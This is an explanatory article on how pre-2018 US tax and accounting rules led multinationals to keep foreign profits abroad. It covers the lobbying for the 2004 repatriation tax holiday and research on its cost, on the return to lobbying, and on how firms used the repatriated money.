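# Trapped offshore corporate cash and lobbying for repatriation tax holidays

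## How US tax law kept foreign profits abroad

"Trapped offshore cash" is money that US multinationals kept in foreign subsidiaries (separate companies they control) before 2018 because bringing it home would have triggered US tax. By 2017 these subsidiaries had built up roughly $2.6 trillion of profits on which their parent companies had not yet paid US tax. Some of this was in cash and securities, but most was in factories, research and other business assets.

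Companies lobbied Congress for a cheap way to bring the money home. In 2004 Congress gave them a repatriation tax holiday, a limited period in which a company could repatriate foreign profits (move them to its US parent, usually as a dividend) at a much reduced tax rate. Companies then campaigned for another holiday but had not won one by 2012. In December 2017 Congress taxed the whole stockpile once, at reduced rates, whether or not companies repatriated it.

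The stockpile grew out of a few ordinary tax rules and one accounting rule.

### Worldwide tax, deferral and the foreign tax credit

Until 2018 the United States taxed its corporations on their worldwide income, at a top rate of 35 percent. Only six countries taxed worldwide income as of 2015, according to Erica York's *Evaluating the Changed Incentives for Repatriating Foreign Earnings*, a paper for the Tax Foundation, a Washington policy group. The usual alternative is a territorial system, under which a country taxes only the profits companies earn inside its borders.

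The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Cuts on Repatriation Earnings as Economic Stimulus* (December 2012) explains that the United States taxed a US-chartered corporation on all its income and a foreign-chartered one only on its income from US sources. The Irish subsidiary of a US drug company is legally an Irish corporation, so the United States generally did not tax its Irish profits until the subsidiary paid them to the parent. This postponement, which tax lawyers call deferral, had no time limit. It did not apply to the profits of a foreign branch, which is legally part of the parent, so those went directly onto the parent's US tax return.

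When a foreign subsidiary paid a dividend to its US parent, the parent could claim a foreign tax credit, which subtracted income tax paid abroad from the US tax on the same income. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes give an example in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*. A US company earns $100 abroad and pays $20 of income tax to the host country. US tax on $100 is $35, so after the $20 credit the company owes $15 when it repatriates the profit. This $15 is the repatriation tax, and it isn't due while the subsidiary keeps the remaining $80.

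The US tax bill therefore depended on where the company earned its profits. A company owed no US tax on profits from a country with a 40 percent tax rate, but it got no refund for the excess foreign tax. It could use the spare credit in another year, up to one year back or ten years forward (Graham, Hanlon and Shevlin 2011, *Real Effects of Accounting Rules*). Companies could also average across countries. Suppose the company in the example earns another $100 in a country that takes $45. It has now paid $65 of foreign tax on $200, against a US charge of $70, so it can repatriate both profits for $5 instead of $15. Companies could bring home profits taxed at high foreign rates with little or no US tax, and had the most reason to leave low-taxed profits abroad.

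Economists have disagreed about how much deferral by itself encouraged companies to wait. Suppose the company can earn the same after-tax return, r, at home and abroad. If it repatriates now, it has $65 to invest, which grows to 65 × (1 + r)ⁿ after n years. If it leaves the $80 abroad, it has 80 × (1 + r)ⁿ after n years and pays the same share of that, 15/80, in repatriation tax. That also leaves 65 × (1 + r)ⁿ, so the company gains nothing by waiting. The Congressional Research Service presents this argument as the "new view" of dividends, which holds that a permanent repatriation tax does not change when a subsidiary pays out. The argument assumes a constant tax rate, so it fails for a company that hopes for a tax holiday. It also fits poorly with some of the evidence. Dharmapala and colleagues cite earlier work by Desai, Foley and Hines, who found that companies operating in low-tax countries,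 where the repatriation tax is highest, repatriated less.

### Subpart F and the limits of deferral

Unlimited deferral would have let a company put its savings into a subsidiary in a tax haven and collect the interest there free of US tax. In the 1960s Congress passed the Subpart F rules, which according to the Congressional Research Service (2004) were meant to stop multinationals from shifting earnings to tax havens. Under these rules, US shareholders who owned at least 10 percent of a controlled foreign company paid tax immediately on its passive income, such as interest, dividends, rents and royalties, and on certain sales between related firms. They could still claim the foreign tax credit.

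Congress kept deferral for active business income such as manufacturing profits. The Carter administration proposed abolishing it in the 1970s but later withdrew the proposal. In 1995 a Treasury official told the Senate Finance Committee that the department was committed to deferral for active income and equally committed to ending it for "incorporated foreign pocketbooks" that earned passive income.

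Under this split, if a subsidiary put its $80 into bonds, the parent owed US tax every year on the interest but owed none on the original profit for as long as the subsidiary held the bonds.

Companies also needed to move profits from where they were earned to where they could be used without passing them through the United States, so they used foreign holding companies, often in tax havens. Procter & Gamble had one in Bermuda with no office and no full-time employees there. When Senate staff asked about it for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011), the company said that running its foreign businesses directly through US subsidiaries would have ended deferral unnecessarily.

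### The accounting rule

Tax was one reason to leave profits abroad. Financial reporting supplied another, and it concerned the profit figure that shareholders see.

Under US accounting rules, a parent company reports its foreign subsidiaries' profits in the year they earn them. It must normally also record the future repatriation tax as an expense that year, before paying it, on the presumption that the profits will eventually come home. A company could avoid recording this expense by declaring that it would keep the profits abroad indefinitely. These profits are called indefinitely reinvested earnings, though many companies say "permanently reinvested". The exception dates from an accounting opinion known as APB 23.

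Besides making the declaration, the company had to produce specific plans for reinvesting the profits and show that the parent had adequate cash from other sources and would not need the subsidiary's money (Brady, Neal and Barthold, 2016, *JCT Estimates $2.6 Trillion in Offshore Corporate Earnings*). Representatives Kevin Brady and Richard Neal had asked Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation for a figure, and Thomas Barthold, its chief of staff, replied by letter.

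In the $100 example, a company that does not make the declaration reports $20 of foreign tax and $15 of future US tax, leaving an after-tax profit of $65. If it makes the declaration, it reports only the $20, and its profit is $80, or 23 percent more. If the company later decides to repatriate the money, it must book the $15 then, which lowers its reported earnings per share. Barthold noted that managers who worry about this may delay repatriation.

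One company with $21 billion of designated earnings had a reported tax rate 6.6 percentage points lower as a result, according to a disclosure reproduced by Graham and colleagues. Leaving profits abroad both saves cash tax and raises reported profit, so company records could not show whether tax or accounting drove the decision. To find out, Graham and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 corporate tax executives. Forty-four percent said that putting off the accounting expense was important when they chose between repatriating profits and reinvesting them abroad. Among publicly traded companies with foreign assets and many intangible assets, such as patents, the share was nearly two-thirds. Executives' ratings of the importance of the accounting expense and the cash tax were not statistically different.

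These are executives' own accounts of their motives, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge the usual weaknesses of surveys. But tax directors had little obvious reason to exaggerate a concern with appearances, and some chief executives made the same point in public. In a 2008 letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, James Tisch of Loews complained of "the accounting penalty for repatriating even a penny of foreign profits". He was probably referring to the presumption that profits come home. A company that brings some money back has a harder time maintaining that the rest will stay abroad. Executives also told the researchers that declaring profits would stay abroad brought their reported tax rates closer to those of foreign competitors, whose home countries charged no such tax.

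The accounting rule also weakens the "new view" as a description of what companies did. Delaying repatriation may not have gained them any cash, but it postponed a drop in their reported profits, possibly forever.

### How large the stockpile was

Accumulated foreign earnings are all the past profits that foreign subsidiaries have not paid to their US parent, including profits they may have spent on factories years ago. Offshore cash is only the part that subsidiaries still hold as cash and securities, though politicians and journalists often described the whole stockpile as cash. Earnings are classified as indefinitely reinvested based on what a company has told its auditors, whether the money is in bonds or a plant.

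Laplante and Nesbitt (2017), in *The relation among trapped cash, permanently reinvested earnings, and foreign cash*, use a narrower definition of "trapped cash". They count only cash that comes from foreign earnings and that a subsidiary holds because of the repatriation tax. This excludes money that a parent lends or contributes to a subsidiary, which the United States would not tax on its return, according to an article for the Wisconsin School of Business. Foreign cash can also far exceed permanently reinvested earnings. Apple's annual report for 2015 put cash in foreign subsidiaries at $186.9 billion and permanently reinvested earnings at $91.5 billion.

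The best figures for the early 2000s cover individual companies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations tabulated the undistributed foreign earnings of the ten companies that later repatriated the most under the 2004 holiday. For the nine with figures for every year from 2000, the combined total rose from $87 billion in 2000 to $150 billion in 2003. These nine are not typical, since the subcommittee picked companies with large foreign earnings to repatriate.

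Estimates of the total profits US companies held offshore became common as the campaign for a second holiday began. The American Action Forum (2011), a think tank that favored cutting the tax on repatriated earnings, quoted figures of $1.3 trillion from Credit Suisse and $1.4 trillion from J.P. Morgan. Just before the 2017 law, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that wanted companies to pay the full tax, put the total at more than $2.6 trillion.

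| Date | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $1.3–1.4 trillion | Profits kept overseas, bank estimates | American Action Forum |
| 2012 | $1.8 trillion | Indefinitely reinvested earnings, Russell 1000 companies | Brady and colleagues |
| 2012 | $2.3 trillion | Accumulated foreign earnings, from tax returns | Brady and colleagues |
| End of 2014 | $690 billion | Offshore cash, S&P 500 companies outside finance | York |
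| 2015 | $2.4 trillion | Indefinitely reinvested earnings, Russell 1000 companies | Brady and colleagues |
| 2015 | $2.6 trillion | Accumulated foreign earnings, projected from 2012 | Brady and colleagues |
| 2016 | $2.6 trillion | Indefinitely reinvested earnings, Russell 1000 companies | York |
| 2017 | Over $2.6 trillion | Accumulated foreign earnings | Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy |
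| End of 2017 | About $1 trillion | Offshore cash, including bonds | York |

The figure of $2.6 trillion appears three times, which makes it look firmer than it is. The Joint Committee's version is a projection by Barthold, who took the 2012 total from tax returns and assumed ordinary growth in the world economy and in company profits. The Russell 1000 version counts only what large listed companies had told their auditors. The Russell 1000 series is the most reliable evidence of growth because the research firm Audit Analytics compiled it the same way each time. It rose by 44 percent in four years.

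In September 2016 Brady's committee announced the Joint Committee's estimate as money "trapped overseas". Barthold had cautioned in his letter that the total included money that companies had already put into factories, equipment and research. York reports a Credit Suisse finding that non-financial companies in the S&P 500 held only 37 percent of their foreign profits in cash at the end of 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Reform* (2017) cites a later Credit Suisse estimate of up to 45 percent.

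### Who held it

By Credit Suisse's count, health care and information technology companies held more than half of the stockpile. At the end of 2010, Pfizer reported $48.2 billion of undistributed foreign earnings, Merck $40.4 billion, Johnson & Johnson $37 billion and IBM $31.1 billion. Together, these four had about 12 percent of Credit Suisse's $1.3 trillion total. Technology companies also held an unusually large share of their cash abroad. In June 2011, the rating agency Moody's projected that US technology companies would keep 79 percent of their cash overseas within three years.

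The credit explains much of this concentration. A drug or software company earns its profit largely from patents and code, which it can assign to a subsidiary in a country with a very low tax rate. If that country taxes a $100 profit at $5, the repatriation tax is $30. An oil company that pays 40 percent to the country where it drills owes no repatriation tax, so it has no tax reason to keep the profit abroad.

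Most of the stockpile appears to have been profits taxed at low rates abroad. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy calculated that companies would owe about $752 billion on their offshore earnings at the full rate, or about 29 cents on each dollar held abroad. The bill in the $100 example is 19 cents per dollar ($15 on the $80 that remains after foreign tax). The higher figure implies that companies had paid foreign tax of less than 10 percent on average.

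### What the money could not do

A subsidiary could spend its deferred profits on a foreign plant, buy a foreign competitor, or hold securities, including US government bonds, and deposits in US banks. It could not pay the money to its parent as a dividend without triggering the US tax. But it is the parent that pays dividends to shareholders, buys back their shares, or builds a laboratory in New Jersey. The parent would have only $65 of the $80 left for those uses after the tax. If the company had designated the profit as indefinitely reinvested, it would also have to report the $15 tax as a new expense.

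Supporters of a change in the law argued that the existing system deprived the US economy of investment. In 2015 the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee complained that it locked out foreign earnings and kept companies from reinvesting them at home. This argument is less convincing for the companies with the most designated earnings, because the accounting rule let them keep the repatriation tax out of their accounts only if they satisfied their auditors that the US parent had enough cash without that money.

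## The campaign for the 2004 tax holiday

Congress passed the holiday as part of the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, a law it needed to end a trade dispute with Europe over a tax break for exporters. Repealing the tax break would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies with profits abroad were one of several groups that wanted a share of that money.

### The export subsidy and the European tariffs

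The tax break dated from 1971. According to Brumbaugh's *A History of the Extraterritorial Income (ETI) and Foreign Sales Corporation (FSC)* (2006), the Nixon administration designed it partly to offset deferral, which favored manufacturing abroad, by letting companies that manufactured at home and exported postpone tax in a similar way. An exporter set up a special US subsidiary, which could be little more than a paper company, and sold its goods through the subsidiary. The exporter could then defer tax indefinitely on 16 to 33 percent of its export income.

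European governments objected almost immediately. In 1976 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), found that the scheme was a prohibited export subsidy. Congress replaced it in 1984 and again in 2000, each time trying to satisfy the trade rules while still helping exporters. WTO panels ruled against both replacements. In 2002 the WTO allowed the European Union to impose up to $4.03 billion in retaliatory tariffs.

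The EU held off while Congress considered repeal, but by early 2004 Congress had not acted. On March 1 the EU put an extra duty of 5 percent on a list of US goods, rising by one percentage point a month to a maximum of 17 percent in March 2005, according to the European Commission's *US Foreign Sales Corporations (FSC)* (2004). The list included textiles, jewelry and toys. The tariffs covered exports worth $4 billion a year, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported, and under the WTO ruling the EU could have imposed as much as $4 billion in tariffs at once. The Commission preferred gradual pressure "geared towards focussing the minds of the U.S. legislators", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW.

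### The contest over the $50 billion

Repealing the export tax break would end the tariffs, but it would also raise taxes on exporters in an election year. It would bring the Treasury about $50 billion, according to Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*. They argue that this money changed the politics of corporate tax. Congress had been reluctant to cut corporate taxes while military spending was widening the budget deficit, but now it could cut some without adding to the deficit. Unemployment and the movement of jobs overseas gave members a reason to favor anything that promised investment at home.

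Exporters without large foreign operations wanted Congress to use the money for a tax break on domestic manufacturing. Multinationals with accumulated foreign earnings wanted a repatriation tax holiday. More than fifty of them, including Apple, Altria, Eli Lilly, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, formed the Homeland Investment Act Coalition to lobby for it. The Coalition for Fair International Taxation, which represented over thirty companies such as Bank of America, General Electric and Wal-Mart, supported their campaign.

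The Senate Finance Committee discussed a tax holiday at a hearing in July 2003, and that September the bank J.P. Morgan published a survey of companies titled "Status Report on Repatriation Legislation". Chen and colleagues place the push for a holiday later, in mid-2004, when some form of corporate tax relief began to look likely. The tariffs seem to have given an existing campaign a bill that Congress had to pass.

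Lobbying records from the period are consistent with a substantial campaign. Chen and colleagues compared lobbying in 2003–2004 with lobbying in 2001–2002 at 880 politically active companies. The 513 with foreign operations raised their spending by an average of $293,000, compared with $73,000 for the 367 without. They also had a larger increase in the number of lobbying reports that listed tax as an issue. The increases were very uneven, however, and the typical company did not raise its lobbying.

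The coalition argued that cutting the repatriation tax would make more US projects worthwhile. Some projects would be profitable if a company could use its own cash but not if it had to borrow or issue shares, and the tax made it expensive to use cash earned abroad. Members of Congress said the holiday would create more than 500,000 jobs over two years by raising investment in the United States. Representative Phil English, who had introduced a version of the bill, told the House that employers would use the money to hire workers, buy equipment and build plants at home instead of in the countries where their earnings were "stranded".

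This argument depends on companies being short of cash at home. If a company already has enough money for every US project it considers worthwhile, cheaper access to foreign profits gives it no new reason to invest. Many economists doubted the promises for this reason, according to Dharmapala and colleagues. Companies with indefinitely reinvested earnings had told their auditors that the US parent had enough cash. Companies' stated plans were also less ambitious than the jobs forecast. In the J.P. Morgan survey and in public statements, firms said they would mainly pay down debt, finance capital spending, and fund research, venture capital and acquisitions, and only some of those uses would add jobs.

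The Senate passed its version of the bill on May 11, 2004, by 92 votes to 5, and the House passed a different version on June 17 by 251 to 178. Both versions contained a holiday. These margins are weak evidence of support for the holiday itself, since members were also voting to end the tariffs and make many other tax changes. The Senate approved the final text on October 11, and it became law later that month.

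Investors seem to have expected the outcome well before then. Dharmapala and colleagues cite Oler, Shevlin and Wilson, who found that the share prices of companies with earnings in low-tax countries rose significantly before the law passed. Two other studies found that companies that later used the holiday lost value around October 11, possibly because shareholders feared that managers would waste the money. Dharmapala and colleagues find the decline hard to interpret, because the Senate's final vote resolved little uncertainty about whether there would be a holiday.

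Exporters also benefited from the Act, which phased out their old tax break over two years and replaced it with a deduction for manufacturing in the United States, whether or not the goods were exported. The EU suspended its tariffs in January 2005 but successfully challenged the phase-out rules at the WTO. Congress repealed those rules in May 2006.

### The terms of the holiday

Under the holiday, a company could deduct 85 percent of the qualifying dividends it received from its foreign subsidiaries. It paid the ordinary rate of up to 35 percent on the rest, so the top rate on the whole dividend was 5.25 percent.

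The company in the $100 example had paid $20 of foreign tax and would normally owe $15 on repatriation. Under the holiday it owed only 15 percent of that, or $2.25, because only $15 of the $100 was taxable. The US tax on that $15 was $5.25, and the company could subtract the $3 of foreign tax it had paid on it.

The saving depended on how much foreign tax the company had already paid:

| Foreign tax on $100 of profit | Repatriation tax normally | Repatriation tax under the holiday | Saving |
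|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $35.00 | $5.25 | $29.75 |
| $5 | $30.00 | $4.50 | $25.50 |
| $20 | $15.00 | $2.25 | $12.75 |
| $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company that had shifted its profits to a tax haven gained far more from the tax holiday than one that had earned the same profits in a high-tax country. Drug and technology companies, which were prominent in the Homeland Investment Act Coalition, had the most low-taxed profit abroad.

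Congress limited the deduction in several ways, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A company could claim it for only one tax year, either the last that began before October 22, 2004, or the one that began in the twelve months after that date. Because companies' tax years start at different times, claims ran from 2004 to 2006, but 86 percent were for 2005.

The dividends also had to be "extraordinary", meaning that they exceeded the company's average over a five-year base period. If a company's subsidiaries had been paying it $1 billion a year and paid $5 billion in the holiday year, $4 billion could qualify. This kept companies from claiming the low rate on their usual dividends.

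Congress also capped the deduction, tying the cap to the accounting rule that had helped keep profits abroad. A company could claim the deduction on up to $500 million or, if larger, the indefinitely reinvested earnings in its most recent audited accounts as of June 30, 2003. A company that had told its auditors it would keep $20 billion abroad indefinitely could therefore bring home up to $20 billion at the reduced rate, while one that had instead booked the future tax as an expense was limited to $500 million. Because the date was more than a year before the law passed, companies could not raise their caps by relabeling profits at the last minute.

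The remaining condition concerned how companies used the money. Each company had to describe the dividends in a domestic reinvestment plan, approved by its senior management and board, for investing them in the United States. The permitted uses included:

- hiring and training US workers
- infrastructure and capital investment
- research and development
- certain acquisitions of businesses with US assets
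- "financial stabilization" to keep or create jobs, which covered repaying debt

The law itself ruled out executive compensation as a use of the repatriated money. Treasury guidance in late 2004 and early 2005 excluded other uses, including dividends to shareholders, share repurchases, portfolio investments and tax payments.

A company did not have to track the repatriated dollars or prove that it had spent them as planned. Kimberly Clausing, an economist, pointed out in 2005 that the rule might therefore have little effect because money is fungible. A company that already intended to spend $1 billion on research could put that research in its plan, pay for it with repatriated profits, and spend the $1 billion it had set aside on anything, including the share repurchases that the rules excluded. The evidence on what companies did in 2005 largely supports her argument.

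The House and Senate negotiators who wrote the final text also tried to keep companies from waiting for another holiday. They described the measure as a temporary stimulus and wrote that there was "no intent to make this measure permanent" or to enact it again. A company that expects a second holiday has more reason to leave its profits abroad until one comes. But the statement could not bind a later Congress.

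### The revenue score

On October 7, 2004, four days before the Senate's final vote on the bill, the Joint Committee on Taxation published an estimate that the holiday would cost the Treasury $3.3 billion over the ten years from 2005 to 2014.

To reach a figure like this, the committee has to estimate what companies would do with and without the holiday. It projected that they would repatriate $235 billion under the holiday, which would raise at most $12.3 billion at the 5.25 percent rate. But it expected that they would have repatriated $100 billion of this anyway, and the Treasury would lose the normal repatriation tax on that amount.

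Some supporters later argued that the holiday had raised money for the government. Companies repatriated $312 billion in qualifying dividends, and 5.25 percent of that is $16.4 billion. This calculation leaves out the tax on the $100 billion that companies would have brought home without a holiday. The subcommittee noted that 35 percent of $100 billion is $35 billion.

That $35 billion is an upper limit, and the actual loss must have been much lower. The score was a loss of $3.3 billion. If it included only the $12.3 billion collected and the normal tax given up, the $100 billion would have yielded less than $16 billion in normal tax. This is probably because in ordinary years companies mostly repatriated highly taxed profits, which owed little after the foreign tax credit.

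A tax holiday brings in revenue at first, as companies rush to use it, but loses revenue in later years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Repatriation tax holiday would increase deficits and push investment overseas* describes this pattern in the cost estimate for a later, much more expensive proposal.

The committee underestimated repatriations by $77 billion. Edward Kleinbard and Patrick Driessen reviewed its $3.3 billion cost estimate in 2008 and concluded that the data then available did not show it to be wrong. Higher repatriations than expected do not by themselves make a holiday more expensive, because the Treasury gains from any extra money that would otherwise have stayed abroad.

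The holiday's official cost of $3.3 billion was about 7 percent of the $50 billion that repeal would free. This probably made it easier for Congress to satisfy both the multinationals and the exporters. The companies stood to save far more than $3.3 billion compared with paying the normal tax on the same dividends, and researchers who studied the lobbying started from that larger figure.

### What the lobbying earned

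Researchers can rarely calculate what a company earns from lobbying. Tax returns are confidential, the benefits of a law often last for years, and companies lobby on many issues at once. The holiday was unusually easy to study because its benefit fell in a single year and companies disclosed the amounts they repatriated in audited accounts.

Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, concluded that companies that lobbied for the holiday earned more than $220 for every $1 they spent. According to their summary, reproduced in the blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), they found 476 companies that had disclosed enough about their repatriations, which totaled $298 billion. They used lobbying and campaign finance records and annual reports to identify 93 of these that had lobbied for the reduced rate. These 93 repatriated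 $208 billion, saved an estimated $62.5 billion in tax, and spent $282.7 million on lobbying, a saving of $221 per dollar spent.

Stephen Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*, 2009) that the estimated return on lobbying was, if anything, conservative, because the $282.7 million included all the companies' tax lobbying in the period, not just lobbying for the holiday. Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion.

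The estimated saving looks too high, though. It comes to 30 cents per dollar repatriated, but a company could save at most 29.75 cents, and only if it had paid no foreign tax. The estimate therefore seems to make little or no allowance for the foreign tax credit, which would have reduced the normal US tax on much of this money.

A bigger problem with the $220 figure is that companies did not have to lobby to use the holiday. The other 383 companies in the sample repatriated $90 billion at the same reduced rate, and a company that had spent nothing while the others lobbied would have received the same tax cut. The $220 is a return to the lobbying companies as a group, and only if Congress would not have passed the holiday without their lobbying. Alexander and colleagues also found that companies that lobbied more repatriated more, even after controlling for size, industry and profitability.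 But companies with more money abroad had more reason to lobby, so this does not show that lobbying caused the gain. Finally, this campaign succeeded, and an estimate of the usual return on lobbying would also have to count the money companies spend on campaigns that fail. Mazza acknowledged that nobody knows whether the return on this one was typical.

Chen and colleagues studied 511 politically active US companies with foreign operations to test whether increasing their political spending more in 2003–2004 led them to repatriate more. A simple comparison would be misleading, because a company's stake in the holiday affects both its political spending and its repatriation. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects political spending but has no other connection to repatriation.

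Their instrument was the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company's political action committee in 2001–2002. They reasoned that a company whose closest ally was a strong conservative would need to spend less to win that ally's support for a tax cut than a company with a more liberal ally. Since these relationships existed before the 2003–2004 campaign, the ally's ideology should not otherwise affect how much the company repatriated.

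They then used the ally's ideology, along with financial characteristics such as cash flow and tax rates, to predict how much each company would raise its political spending, and estimated how repatriation varied with this predicted spending. For the median company, which had $5.1 billion in assets, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings.

A saving of $32.35 million implies about $404 million of extra repatriation. Chen and colleagues assumed that the company had paid foreign tax at the sample median of 25.59 percent, which leaves normal US tax of 9.41 percent, or $38 million, of which the holiday removed 85 percent.

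Chen and colleagues describe their result as nearly an order of magnitude below the $220 and attribute the difference to their more rigorous method. But much of the difference comes from their assumption about foreign tax. If they had assumed none, as the 30 cents per dollar in the other study implies, the same $404 million would have saved the company $120 million. The 93 lobbying companies were also probably much larger than the median company in the later study, since they saved an average of $670 million each, and larger companies had more to gain from each dollar of lobbying.

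The $32 return also depends on choosing $1 million as the increase in spending. Chen and colleagues used the cube root of the change in spending to keep a few very large changes from dominating the results, so the predicted return per dollar falls as the increase grows. Raising lobbying by $8 million instead of $1 million only doubles the predicted saving, and the return falls to about $8 per $1. At $293,000, the average increase in the sample, the return is about $73 per $1.

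The $32 estimate is also statistically unreliable. An instrument has to predict the suspected cause strongly enough to be useful, which researchers test with the F-statistic. Chen and colleagues used a minimum of 8.94, but for the increase in lobbying spending, their instrument's F-statistic was only 2.79. The instrument passed for two other measures of political activity, campaign contributions and the number of tax-related lobbying reports. It also passed easily, at 39.59, for each company's total lobbying in 2003–2004. That version gives a saving of $7.21 million for $1 million of lobbying, compared with $21.6 million without the instrument, which suggests that simple comparisons do overstate the return.

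The instrument could also fail if some industries both favor conservative members of Congress and have less to gain from a holiday. If oil companies, for example, gave mainly to conservatives and paid high taxes abroad, they would repatriate less under the holiday regardless of what they spent on lobbying. Chen and colleagues controlled for foreign tax rates, but only by noting whether a company's average rate was below 35 percent.

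The researchers treat their estimated return of $32 per dollar as an upper bound because they counted political spending only in 2003–2004. Companies may have spent money earlier to build the relationships that helped them win, or to promote a holiday. If so, the true cost was higher and the return on each dollar lower. They tried to limit this problem by measuring increases over each company's earlier spending. The bound accounts only for this source of error, so a company with a foreign tax rate below the median could still have earned more than $32.

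Both studies also measure the saving against the full repatriation tax on everything companies brought home. But without the holiday, companies would have left much of this money abroad and paid no US tax on it. The Joint Committee projected that this would be true of $135 billion out of $235 billion. For these profits, companies gained the use of the money at home, which was worth at least the tax they chose to pay but could be worth far less than the 30 cents on the dollar that Alexander and colleagues counted.

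A study based on market value rather than tax savings gives a smaller return. In January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, which brought intense scrutiny of lobbying and limited lobbyists' influence. *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) found that companies lost about $1.2 million in market value around the time of the plea for every extra $100,000 they had spent on lobbying over the previous three years. That is $12 per $1 spent on lobbying on all issues, and it includes only the value that investors thought the scandal had destroyed.

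Borisov and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that some of the value of lobbying came from potentially unethical practices. Chen and colleagues caution that high returns are not proof of bribery. Many groups compete for politicians' limited time, and a company shows them that an issue matters to it by spending heavily on that issue.

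## What firms did with the money they brought home in 2005

Under the holiday, 843 companies repatriated $312 billion in dividends that qualified for the low rate. US multinationals repatriated an average of $62 billion a year from 2000 to 2004, then $299 billion in 2005 and $102 billion in 2006, according to official figures cited by Dharmapala and colleagues. These yearly figures cover all repatriated profits, while the $312 billion covers only dividends claimed under the holiday, some of them in 2004 or 2006. After the holiday, companies placed more earnings overseas than ever before, according to the law professor Thomas Brennan in *What Happens After a Holiday?*.

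Brennan (2014), in *Where the Money Really Went*, found that the 20 largest repatriators brought home 56 percent of the repatriated cash. Faulkender and Petersen (2012), in *Investment and Capital Constraints*, searched annual reports and found 442 companies that had used the holiday. Of these, 26 were drug companies, which repatriated more than $104.5 billion. Makers of computers and office equipment brought home another $28 billion. Seven of the companies that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations surveyed took at least 90 percent of their repatriated money from tax havens.

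The accounting researchers Michaele Morrow and Robert Ricketts studied 596 multinationals with foreign earnings and found that fewer than 60 percent repatriated any during the holiday. Together the companies brought home about 44 percent of the amount they could have. Some had better investments abroad. Others, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Did Multinationals Use a Foreign Earnings Tax Holiday To Burnish Their Financials*, seem to have chosen an amount that would make their reported profits match analysts' forecasts. Repatriating could lower or raise reported profit, because a company that had declared its profits indefinitely reinvested had to book the 5.25 percent tax as a new expense, while one that had already booked the full future tax could cancel most of it.

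The holiday applied only to cash, and many subsidiaries had put their profits into factories and equipment. About a quarter of the repatriating companies that Faulkender and Petersen studied brought home more cash than the whole company held at the end of the year before or after. Some of their subsidiaries borrowed from outside lenders to pay the dividend. Brennan also found that companies borrowed and sold property to fund repatriations (*Cash-Flow and Market Response to Repatriation*, 2008).

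### Investment, jobs and research

Comparing companies that repatriated a lot with those that repatriated little would not show whether the holiday raised spending in the United States. A company that already planned to build a plant might repatriate money to pay for it, and the holiday would then look like the cause. A company with high profits at home might invest more and need less money from abroad, which would hide any effect the holiday had.

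Dharmapala and colleagues dealt with this by using differences that predated the holiday and determined how much each company stood to save from it. They had access to confidential surveys that multinationals file with the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency. The surveys record US and foreign operations separately, which published accounts often do not, and cover repatriations in ordinary years as well as in 2005. After matching the surveys to company accounts, they had a sample of 924 companies in 2005, of which 261 repatriated profits.

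Their basic equation, for each company in each year, was:

V = β × R + controls + company effect + year effect

V is an outcome, such as US capital spending, and R is the amount repatriated, both as a share of the company's assets. The controls are debt, cash, profitability and a measure of investment opportunities. The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes common to all companies in a given year. β is the change in the outcome, in dollars, for each extra dollar repatriated.

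Because companies choose how much to repatriate, the researchers replaced actual repatriations with a prediction based on two instruments, both measured in 2004 and applied only to 2005. The first was whether the repatriation tax on a company's foreign profits, relative to its assets, was above the median. The second was whether the company had a subsidiary in a tax haven or a foreign holding company, which made it easier to keep profits out of reach of US tax. Companies with both features raised their average repatriations from $23.4 million in 2004 to $122 million in 2005, while the average for other companies rose from $17.2 million to $31.9 million. The F-statistic for the two instruments together was 10.9, just above the usual minimum of 10.

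The table gives their main estimates. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, is a rough 95 percent range.

| Outcome | Estimated change per extra $1 repatriated | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|
| US capital spending | Less than $0.01 | –$0.25 to $0.26 |
| US wages and benefits | –$0.23 | –$1.29 to $0.82 |
| Research and development, worldwide | –$0.15 | –$0.39 to $0.10 |
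| Property, plant and equipment, worldwide | $0.29 | –$0.48 to $1.05 |
| US parent's debt | –$0.12 | –$2.18 to $1.95 |
| Chief executive's pay | Less than $0.01 | –$0.03 to $0.04 |
| Payouts to shareholders | $0.92 | $0.09 to $1.76 |

Dharmapala and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only on payouts to shareholders, and they conclude that the tax holiday did not increase domestic investment, employment or research. They got similar results using average spending over 2005 to 2007, so companies do not seem to have saved the money and invested it a year or two later.

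These null results are not equally strong. The estimate for capital spending rules out a large effect, since at most about a quarter of each extra dollar could have gone into US plants and equipment. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Estimates of TCJA Repatriation of Foreign Earnings on Investment and GDP* (2018) reports this finding as less than one cent of new US investment per dollar and leaves out the uncertainty. The wage estimate in the table is too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase. When the researchers ran the test in dollars instead of shares of assets, the upper limit was about 29 cents of extra wages per dollar. The debt estimate gives almost no information about whether companies paid down loans, which was a permitted use of the money.

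### Shareholder payouts and the spending rules

Shareholder payouts rose by an estimated $0.92 for each extra dollar repatriated, mostly through share repurchases ($0.79). Repurchases suit a one-time gain because a company can stop them the next year, while investors tend to treat a higher dividend as a promise to keep paying it.

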